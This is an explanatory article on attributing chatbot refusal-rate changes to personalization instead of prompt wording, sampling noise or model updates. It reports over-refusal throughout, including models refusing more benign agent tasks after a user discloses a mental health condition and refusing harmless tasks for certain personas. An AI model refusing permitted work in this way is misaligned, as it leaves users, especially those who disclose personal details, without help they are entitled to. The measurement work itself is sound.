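# Attributing Changes in Refusal Rates to Personalization Rather Than Prompt Variation

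## What it means for personalization to change a refusal rate

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies to their input. A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, and the refusal rate is the share of requests that a chatbot declines, under a stated rule for what counts as declining. Many chatbots also personalize their answers by giving the model information about the user, such as a job, an illness or last week's conversation, along with the request. The chatbot may then refuse one user's question but answer the same question from another user.

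Researchers want to know how often a model's refusals change when it is given information about the user, and whether that information caused the change. The second question is harder to answer because refusal rates also change when someone rewords a prompt, when a company updates its model, and sometimes when nobody has changed anything.

### Counting refusals

The measured refusal rate depends heavily on what counts as a refusal, even when the replies are the same. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests many models on biology research prompts, reports a refusal rate of 31.5% under one rule and 47.3% under a looser one that also counts partial compliance. Partial answers are common partly by design. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an approach in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to the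 rest. A reply can also count as a refusal without ever saying no. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) classifies a reply as an indirect refusal if it offers alternatives without answering the original question.

A refusal doesn't have to come from the model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, distinguishes three layers: a classifier that stops a request before or while the model answers, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished text. On 7,664 test prompts, the classifier stopped Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 794 times, while the model wrote 790 refusals. A study that counted only written refusals would have missed about half of the refusals users encountered. This matters for personalization because a user's details might influence one layer and never reach another.

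Over-refusal means refusing a request that is harmless. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) writes the over-refusal rate of a model *M* as an average over a set *X* of harmless requests:

$$ORR(M) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} D(M(x))$$

Here *M(x)* is the model's answer to request *x*, and *D* equals 1 if a detector labels that answer a refusal and 0 if it doesn't. The detector can be a list of stock refusal phrases, as in that paper, or a judge, usually another language model, that reads the answer and labels it. The formula has no symbol for the user, so it assumes that the answer depends only on the request, which is no longer true when the model is personalized.

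### How user information gets in

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless other software supplies it. Information about a user reaches the model as input alongside the request, most simply as a short bio that the user types into the message. A profile is any text in the model's input that describes a user, whoever put it there.

Custom instructions are text that users write once to tell the chatbot about themselves or how to answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that they apply to all chats. Developers who use the model's API, the interface for other programs, can get a similar effect with a system message, which is text that comes before the conversation. Researchers can therefore imitate custom instructions without opening an account for every simulated user.

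Memory is information from earlier conversations, either saved as notes or retrieved when it seems relevant. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics as the user chats, and on paid plans it can also search old conversations and use what it finds in the current one. By default it doesn't save information about health, religion, politics and similar matters, so a test that adds a medical fact to a profile may use information that many users' memories don't contain. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it doesn't search a user's history for every response. A reply to a signed-in user can therefore contain no personalization. Google says Gemini uses past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps.

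The natural baseline is the anonymous condition, which some papers call the stateless baseline: the same request with no user-specific information. This is easy to arrange through an API but harder in a consumer app. According to Anthropic, Claude's incognito chats can still draw on the user's personal preferences and custom styles. With memory turned off, ChatGPT still uses some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. In May 2026, OpenAI described one such use, "safety summaries", which are short notes about worrying earlier conversations that inform when ChatGPT refuses or de-escalates in a later one. OpenAI keeps these summaries separate from personalization, but they still tie a refusal to one user's history, and a tester who assumed that turning memory off made the test anonymous could miss them.

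### The causal question

For a given user and request, the effect of personalization is the difference between the reply the chatbot would give with that user's information in its input and the reply it would give without it. Statisticians call these two replies potential outcomes. In medicine, no one can observe both outcomes, because a patient either takes the drug on a given day or doesn't. With a language model, a researcher can come much closer by sending the same request in two fresh conversations, only one of which includes the user's information.

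There is a wrinkle. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one input can produce a refusal now and an answer a minute later. It makes more sense, then, to treat each potential outcome as a probability. Write *p<sub>i</sub>(u)* for the probability that the chatbot refuses request *i* when it has information about user *u*, and *p<sub>i</sub>(0)* for the probability that it refuses the same request in the anonymous condition. Over *N* requests and *M* users, the average effect is

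$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{u=1}^{M}\left[p_i(u) - p_i(0)\right]$$

The effect of personalization is the personalized refusal probability minus the anonymous one, averaged over every pairing of a request with a user. A positive result means personalization raises the refusal rate. Jordan uses the same method for a different question, measuring each request's compliance rate over ten runs in each condition and averaging the difference between conditions over 60 requests.

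The same *i* appears in both terms, so the formula compares refusals on the same prompt. A company's logs could show more refusals for signed-in users than for anonymous visitors without personalization being the cause, because the two groups may ask for different things. The formula also gives every pairing of user and prompt equal weight, including pairings that rarely occur, such as a retired teacher asking how to configure a web server. Weighting the pairings by how often they occur in a company's traffic could give a different number for the same model. An average of zero is also compatible with more refusals for some users and fewer for others.

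### Three effects under one name

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmless requests to a chatbot through the API with no user information, and the chatbot refuses 30. When the tester sends the same requests from a signed-in account with a profile and several months of history, the chatbot refuses 36. The refusal rate has risen by six percentage points, or 20% in relative terms. The tester might naturally report that the chatbot refuses more because of who the user is.

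The tester then runs two more conditions through the API. The first adds a placebo context, a paragraph about nothing in particular that matches the profile in length, form and position, and the chatbot refuses 33. The second replaces that paragraph with the profile itself, and the chatbot refuses 34. Counts from four single runs would vary a good deal by chance, but we take them at face value for now.

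| Effect | Comparison it needs | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Having any profile text | Placebo context against anonymous condition | 33 − 30 = 3 points |
| What the text says about the user | Profile against placebo context | 34 − 33 = 1 point |
| The whole personalized product | Signed-in account against anonymous interface | 36 − 30 = 6 points |

Only one of the six points comes from what the profile says. Adding any extra paragraph would produce three of them, and the last two come from something else in the signed-in product, perhaps retrieved history, the company's own system message or an additional filter. None of the three results is wrong, but which one is useful depends on the question. A company deciding whether to ship the feature needs the full six-point difference, while someone worried about discrimination needs the one point that comes from the profile's content. For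 a worry about a single fact, such as a religion or a diagnosis, the right comparison is between profiles that are identical except for that fact.

Changes in real refusal rates can be broken down in much the same way. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested eight models on AgentHarm, a set of 176 multi-step jobs for models that act through software tools, with harmful and benign versions. Each job ran with no bio, with an ordinary bio (a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and sometimes travels), and with the same bio plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On the benign jobs, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, refused 27.8%, then 38.1%, then 46.0%. Someone who compared only the first and last conditions would have attributed the whole 18-point increase to the disclosure, but about 10 points came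 with the ordinary bio. The remaining 8-point increase was not statistically significant after Yildirim's correction for testing many models, and neither was the added sentence's effect on refusals in any other model.

Even the ten points mix the effect of adding text with the effect of telling the model something about the user, because the ordinary bio does both and Yildirim had no placebo context to separate them. A smaller test on three models hints that content matters, since sentences about a physical disability or a chronic health condition did not consistently reproduce the shifts that came with the mental health sentence. Yildirim allows that a keyword may have triggered a safety layer, or that the bio may have changed how much weight the model gave to its instructions.

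*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) is the closest model for a study of the whole product. In it, 800 people pasted 13 fixed questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and the researchers put the same questions to the underlying models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) through repeated API calls. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the answers from users' accounts when the question was which companies the user might like. The study measured recommendations and benchmark answers, not refusals, and the gap it found includes the effects of every difference between the app and the API. The researchers also tried to imitate the accounts by pasting in borrowed chat histories or made-up profiles. On the recommendation questions, histories gave less varied answers than real accounts did, while profiles tended to give more varied ones,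 so a pasted profile is at best a rough substitute for the product.

### What else could turn 30 into 36

A user with months of history differs from a new user in more ways than the history. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem when studying people's attitudes. In the study, 992 participants sought advice from language models daily for five days. Several changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure, with personalization playing little part, which was clear because one group used a model without personalization. For changes in refusal rates, there are five such alternatives to personalization as the explanation.

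The plainest is chance. The anonymous chatbot that refused 30 requests might refuse 35 if the tester ran it again.

Wording may also affect the refusal rate, and a tester can't change a fact about the user without changing words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%, so the first result is little evidence of sensitivity to gender. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, addressed this problem for refusals by testing 15 personas on 16 models with nine paraphrases of the prompts. Personas affected the refusal rate less in more capable models, so the choice of model matters too.

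Added text can change refusal rates even when it contains no user information. In Jordan's experiment, putting one harmless factual question and its answer before a request made all nine models less likely to comply, by between 3.7 and 34.5 points. The requests were unusual (name the worst institution of some kind), and an earlier exchange isn't a user profile, but the result is a reason not to assume that extra text has no effect. Whether this effect counts as a rival explanation to personalization depends on the question, since for the company shipping the feature it is part of what the feature does.

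The model may have changed between the two runs. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study did not point to a fixed version, so the same test a month later could reach a different model under the same name. If the tester ran the anonymous condition on Monday and the signed-in account on Friday, any change in refusals caused by an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of personalization.

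Finally, the judge may misclassify answers more often in one condition than in the other. A personalized answer might open with "Given your asthma, please check with your doctor first" and then give full instructions. If the judge counted this opening as a refusal, the measured refusal rate for personalized prompts would rise even though users received the same instructions. Yildirim did not show the judge the bios but still warned that hedging in an answer could affect the judge's scores.

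### Which way the rate moves

Whether a higher refusal rate is good or bad depends on which requests the chatbot refused. If personalization leads the chatbot to refuse fewer harmful requests, it makes the chatbot less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how memories of a user's emotional state or circumstances can make an unsafe request seem more justifiable. Refusing more harmless requests makes the chatbot less useful, and if those refusals result from what particular users have disclosed, those users get worse service.

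Harmful and benign requests therefore need separate refusal rates. In Yildirim's data, the bio with the disclosure raised Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmful tasks from 94.3% to 95.5%. On benign tasks, the refusal rate rose by 18 percentage points, and the model's average completion score fell from 59.5% to 44.6%. Pooling the two sets gives an increase of almost ten points, which could be mistaken for an improvement in safety, although nearly all of it comes from refusing benign tasks.

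Whether a request is harmless can depend on the user, though. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. For example, a strict fasting plan is reasonable for most adults but risky for someone recovering from an eating disorder. A chatbot that refuses to give the plan only to the person in recovery has used the profile well, but a benchmark that labels the request harmless for all users will count this as over-refusal.

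## Repeating the same prompt: how much refusals vary by chance

Chance is the easiest rival explanation to measure because the test needs no profile. A tester sends the same request to the same model several times, changing nothing, and counts the refusals. Any effect of a profile has to be distinguishable from the variation between these runs.

### How one input produces different answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *j* has the score *z<sub>j</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

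$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose only two opening words have a realistic chance, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Sure" with a score of 1. The reply opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 81% at 0.7, and 97% at 0.3. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

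The random draws come from a number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and probabilities give the same choices, but a new seed can lead to a different reply. Sampling noise is the variation these random choices cause between answers to an identical input.

The first few tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the model refuses. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a reply that opens with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that in a model with no reasoning stage, the choice between refusing and complying occurs at the very start of the reply.

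Setting the temperature to 0 to avoid random variation would change what the test measures. If a profile raised the probability of opening with "Sorry" from 30% to 45%, greedy decoding would produce "Sure" both times and the test would show no effect. A rise from 45% to 55% would look like a complete switch from answering to refusing. Jordan left every sampling setting at the provider's default because that is what ordinary users get.

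### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme case in which adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> returns 0, while doing the subtraction first returns 0.1. A token's score depends on many such sums, so when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

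According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order changes between runs because the batch size changes. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer to a request can depend on how many other people are using the service. For language models, the lab rejects the common explanation that a graphics chip's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result each time.

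The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

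Later work has mostly dealt with how much this fix slows servers and what it fails to cover. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a repeatable answer could force a whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. That may be why operators mostly use these modes for debugging. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixed kernels aren't enough, because answers also depend on how the server divides up a long prompt and whether it reuses stored work. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a server altered 33 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems. Their method removes this variation and takes only 4% to 17% longer per token than a standard server,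 so repeatable answers may become more common. For now, a tester using a commercial API shouldn't assume that temperature 0 gives repeatable answers.

Few of these differences change whether the model refuses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) varied the batch size at temperature 0 on three small models, and automatic scoring found changed labels in 0.51% of safety cases. One reviewer read 63 candidate changes and judged 17 to be real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Automatic scoring across 15 models gave rates from zero to 2.39%. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the candidates, and 22 changed label on standard software while none did with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that batch-dependent computation causes the label changes, though only on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and one type of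 chip.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, found somewhat more variation. Only 12% to 58% of answers were identical between repeated greedy runs, and the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall results changed much less than the individual verdicts. Inference nondeterminism, the variation that remains when random word choice is off, therefore usually has a small effect on refusals.

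### Larsen's experiment

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much random word choice adds to the variation in refusals. It used 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. The prompts went to four open models released in 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B (B stands for billions of parameters). Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 20 answers per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

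For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label. Larsen calls this share the flip rate. One odd answer out of 20 is enough for a prompt to count, so the flip rate rises with the number of runs and is not the chance that two runs disagree. A prompt with a 90% chance of refusal and a 10% chance of compliance would have a 41% chance of mixed labels over five runs and an 88% chance over 20.

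The 20 answers also mix the effects of changing the seed and changing the temperature. Most tests keep the temperature fixed, so the more useful figure is the share of prompts whose labels differed across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
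| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

To show how badly a prompt's answers disagree, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index. For a prompt with *N* answers, of which *n<sub>c</sub>* have the label *c*, the index is the share held by the most common label:

$$SSI = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

The index equals 1 when all the answers have the same label and 1/3 when they divide evenly among the three labels. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, for an index of 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if its index is below 0.8, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable. So more than half of the prompts with mixed labels still had one label on at least 16 of their 20 answers.

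Calculating a refusal rate requires only two labels, and merging the three into two reduces the variation. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels under the three-way scheme. Counting partial answers as compliance lowers this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowers it to 11.4%, less than half the three-way figure.

Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, but the judge labeled those answers inconsistently on nine of them, so at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips were judge noise. For Llama, this happened on one prompt out of 643. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. The true number for Qwen 2.5 could be much higher. If the judge were just as inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 flips even if the model's answers never changed.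 The 7.8% in the table is best read as an upper estimate of how often these models' own decisions changed across five greedy runs.

Larsen also measured how often a single run gives the wrong label for a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge, one answer matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. With the temperature fixed and the majority taken over five seeds, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures are slightly too high because the single answer is itself counted in the majority. A 7.5% error rate on individual prompts changes the overall refusal rate by less than 7.5 points, since some of the errors cancel.

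### Borderline requests carry most of the noise

The variation differed widely by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 that asked for copyrighted material. Their average stability index was 0.568, and 89.3% were unstable. The 15 prompts about self-harm averaged 0.990, and none was unstable. The gap is large, though 15 prompts is a small group and keyword sorting is crude. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

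The mathematics of a single prompt shows why this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the model refuses the prompt, and score each run 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. One run has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If a tester averages *K* independent runs, the variance of the measured refusal rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The numerator is largest when *p* is 0.5 and is zero when *p* is 0 or 1. For a borderline request with *p* = 0.5 and five runs, the variance is 0.25/5 = 0.05, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.22, or 22 percentage points. There is a 37.5% chance that the five runs will give at most one refusal or at least four. For a request with *p* = 0.99, the standard deviation is about 4 points, and all five runs will be refusals 95% of the time. Going from five runs to 20 halves the standard deviation in both cases.

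Two test sets with the same refusal rate can therefore have very different amounts of noise. The invented chatbot described earlier refused 30 of 100 harmless requests from an anonymous user and 36 from a signed-in one. If it always refuses the same 30 and never refuses the other 70, a second anonymous run will give exactly 30 again, so a rise to 36 can't be due to chance. If it instead always refuses 10, never refuses 50, and is equally likely to refuse or answer each of the remaining 40, it will still refuse 30 on average, but a second anonymous run will exceed the first by six or more about 11% of the time by chance alone.

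Requests that the model always refuses or always answers add almost no noise, but a user profile is also unlikely to change their outcome. A profile is most likely to matter for borderline requests, where the outcome also varies by chance. The number of runs therefore has to suit the prompts in the test, and a noise level from Larsen's mixture of harmful requests can't be assumed to apply to a set of harmless medical questions.

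### Larger, newer and reasoning models

Evidence from larger and newer models is thin. Some evaluations do repeat their prompts. *RefusalBench* ran each of its 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models at temperature 0.7, so its refusal rates average out some of the noise. Jordan ran the most direct test of repeatability in August 2026. When one of six commercial models had refused a request from outside the harmful set once, Jordan sent that request to the same model four more times. Among requests with at least three answers on which both judges agreed, the share that got both refusals and non-refusals was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

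These percentages depend heavily on how Jordan handled disagreements between judges, which are most common for borderline answers. Under other defensible rules, the share for GPT-5.6 sol ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, and the most permissive rule put all six models between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises treating the shares as orders of magnitude and not ranking the models by them. The shares also exclude requests that a model answered the first time but might have refused the second, so they can't show how much its overall refusal rate would change.

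Choosing prompts by their first result biases the comparison. Some of the requests that a model refuses once are borderline ones it refused by chance, so it will refuse fewer of them on a second try. If the tester adds a profile for the second try, the drop will look like an effect of the profile. Selecting requests with mixed results causes a similar shift. Jordan reports 42.3% compliance in the runs used for selection and 23.1% in a fresh run of the same condition. The tester therefore needs to run the anonymous condition again after choosing the prompts.

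Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which adds another source of random variation. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts at temperature 0.6. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought, and from each chain, five answers. An automatic evaluator scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.212 across all answers to a prompt and 0.108 across answers from the same chain. For GPT-OSS-20B, which refused far more consistently, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003.

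Part of that drop is an artifact of splitting 25 answers into groups of five. If one answer scores 1 and the other 24 score 0, the standard deviation is 0.196 overall but averages only 0.08 within the groups, even if the chain of thought had no influence. Individual prompts give stronger evidence that it does have an influence. For one request about identity theft, the researchers drew ten answers from each of five chains. Two chains led to full compliance all ten times and the other three to refusal all ten times, which would almost never happen by chance. The first sentence of the reasoning often predicted whether the model would comply. The model nearly always complied when its reasoning opened with "trying to figure out" how someone might commit the crime, and refused when it opened with "someone is asking me."

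The variance formula assumes independent runs, but answers that share a chain of thought are not independent. For the identity theft request, ten answers from one chain give little more information than a single run. Each repetition has to start from the prompt and generate new reasoning. Otherwise, the tester will underestimate the noise and may attribute to the profile a difference that came from the chain.

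## Rewording the request or the profile

Repeated runs show how much refusals vary when the input stays the same. But adding a profile changes the input, and any change to the input can alter the model's decision, even one that preserves its meaning. A tester who sees more refusals after adding "I am a nurse" needs to know how much rewording the request or the profile would change the refusal rate.

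Rewording a request can change the refusal rate a great deal. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, used nine phrasings to ask OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in 100 American cities. The model never refused when asked for a list of well-regarded options. For doctors and nursing homes, it refused 64% to 84% of the time when asked which one it would pick for a family member or would trust most.

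Someone looking for a nursing home might type any of the nine phrasings, but their meanings differ slightly. Asking for a list of well-regarded homes is a request for information, while asking which one to pick for a relative is closer to seeking personal advice. A tester can attribute a change in refusal rate to wording alone only if the meaning stays fixed, which is hard to ensure.

### ParaGuard

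Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to do this on a large scale. They drew 2,000 seed prompts from three public test collections and generated five paraphrases of each by swapping words, changing the register, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting the sentence. The resulting set, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts.

Each paraphrase had to pass three filters. Its similarity in meaning to the seed, as scored by the small language model MiniLM-L6-v2, had to be at least 0.60. Its character overlap with the seed could be at most 0.90, which excluded trivial edits. Its combined score from three automatic safety classifiers had to be between 0.30 and 0.70, which excluded both clearly harmful and clearly innocent prompts. ParaGuard therefore consists largely of borderline prompts, where refusals also vary most by chance.

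Nine models answered the prompts at temperature 0, with the same safety instruction around each prompt. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B, with OpenAI's o3 at 8.15%. These rates don't show how often a model accepts one wording and refuses another. Anonto and colleagues don't report that share directly, and their similar-sounding "confusion rate" measures something else.

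To calculate it, their software takes each refused prompt *r* and finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, whichever seed they came from. It then scores each pair of an accepted prompt *a* and the refused prompt *r*:

$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,Q$$

*D* is the average distance between the numerical representations of the two prompts' tokens. *P* is the difference in the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens, and *Q* is the difference in how predictable each whole prompt is to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score over the five pairs is at least 0.75.

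Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts (4.65% and 4.66%), but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals are far more often inconsistent with its acceptances of similar prompts. They may be right, but all three terms in the measure grow as the prompts become less alike, so a high score could also mean that the nearest accepted prompts were poor matches. For Mistral 7B, the highest confusion rate (64.3%) was in a group of prompts that they describe as similar on the surface but with some drift in meaning. Close paraphrases of low-risk prompts had the next highest rate, at 59.4%, so poor matching is unlikely to fully explain Mistral's score.

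The refusal counts can limit the simpler figure, the share of groups that contain both a refusal and an answer. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 204 prompts, so its share is at most 204 of the 2,000 groups, or about 10%. The true share could be near zero if those refusals were concentrated in a few groups. Llama 2 13B refused more than half of all prompts, so its counts give no useful limit.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports the simpler figure, but for guard models, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's answers. The figure is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. For Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, this was 0.25% among answers the model had confidently rated safe, 50% among those it had confidently rated unsafe, and 83% among those in between. Like Larsen's flip rate, the figure rises with the number of attempts.

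### Does a similarity of 0.60 mean the same meaning?

ParaGuard's filter relies on an encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two sentences with embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Judging by the evidence, a score of 0.60 or more doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase asks for the same thing.

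In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a working software check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It used the same cut-off with a different encoder. The check missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, and the lowest similarity among them was 0.832. One edit turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A score that mostly tracks wording can rate a reversal as a closer match than a faithful paraphrase, because reversing an instruction often takes a single word, while a paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. The test was small and covered one system, but the scores were so far above 0.60 that the cut-off had no effect.

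Encoders differ in this respect. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) compared 60 of them on 1,000 sentences, each with several small edits. Most of the encoders trained on a very broad mix of sentence pairs scored a sentence and its negation as more similar than two sentences that differed by a synonym. Encoders trained on paraphrase collections usually scored the synonym pair as more similar, except for a very small version of MiniLM, which is from the same family as ParaGuard's encoder.

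Raising the similarity cut-off helps only to a limited extent. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of adversarial paraphrasing, used a cut-off of 0.825 with another encoder, and about a third of the pairs that passed were still not paraphrases according to its annotated data (precision 0.671). *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined a similarity score with checks on whether the edit followed its instructions and sounded natural. When people applied the same criteria to synonym swaps that had passed, a third failed. The human judgments were also imperfect, since two annotators agreed on synonym swaps only slightly more often than chance would predict.

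Some of the differing decisions in ParaGuard may therefore be sensible responses to real changes in the request, especially where a paraphrase "hardened" a keyword. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used a stricter procedure that combined language-model judges with a test of whether each sentence implies the other. People checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure more than 92% of the time on all four datasets. In the strictest version, a paraphrase was kept only if every judge accepted it. But these were mathematics and factual questions, for which equivalence is easier to judge than for borderline requests.

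Some edits add information, so they aren't paraphrases. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), stating the requester's motivation raised the refusal rate of eight models from 55% to 63%. On another set of prompts, spelling out the facts that the requester wanted to hide raised it from 49% to 65%. A user profile also adds information, so a test has to vary both the profile's content and its wording.

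### Ranking personas against wording, task and model

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues varied the persona, the wording, the task and the model at once. The 15 personas were short labels for gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a Muslim person" or "a transgender man". The 16 open models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Newer versions have since replaced all of them. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), judging how polite a text is, and judging how offensive it is. All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was an over-refusal.

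The nine wordings combined three phrasings of the question with three answer formats. The model could answer freely, had to give only a label, or had to pick one of the listed options and give only the label.

Fifteen personas and nine wordings make 135 combinations for every text, or about 1.7 million prompts per model. The researchers instead used nested random sampling, drawing ten combinations at random for each text, which reduced the total to 127,010 prompts per model. Each persona appeared in about 2,000 inference prompts and more than 3,000 prompts for each of the other tasks. The mix of wordings was similar across personas, so a large difference between two personas is unlikely to come from the wordings.

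Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 1.37% for inference, 5.64% for politeness and 14.68% for offensiveness. Refusal rates varied more between models than between tasks. On offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of prompts and Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. The two Llama 2 models account for about 70% of the offensiveness average, and without them that average would be 5.1%.

To rank the four factors, the researchers calculated how much knowing one factor tells you about the chance of a refusal. For a yes-or-no outcome, their measure is based on the distance between the refusal rate for each value of a factor and the overall rate. Leaving out a rescaling step that doesn't affect the ranking, it can be written as

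$$S(X) = \sum_x P(X=x)\,\bigl|P(\text{refusal}\mid X=x) - P(\text{refusal})\bigr|$$

If the three tasks count equally, for example, the overall refusal rate is 7.2%. The rates for the individual tasks differ from it by 5.9, 1.6 and 7.5 points, or about 5 points on average. On this measure, the choice of model mattered most, followed by task, persona and wording.

They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a refusal while holding the other three constant. Its coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 1 between two coefficients multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table compares the values with the lowest and highest odds for each factor. It leaves out two Qwen 2.5 models because they refused so rarely that their coefficients mean little.

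| Factor | Lowest odds of refusal | Highest odds of refusal | Gap in coefficients | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 2 13B | 9.32 | about 11,000 |
| Task | Inference | Offensiveness | 4.16 | 64 |
| Persona | Able-bodied person | Black person | 2.74 | 15 |
| Wording | Label only, "would a … classify the following text" | Free answer, "given a text, would a … classify it" | 1.97 | 7 |

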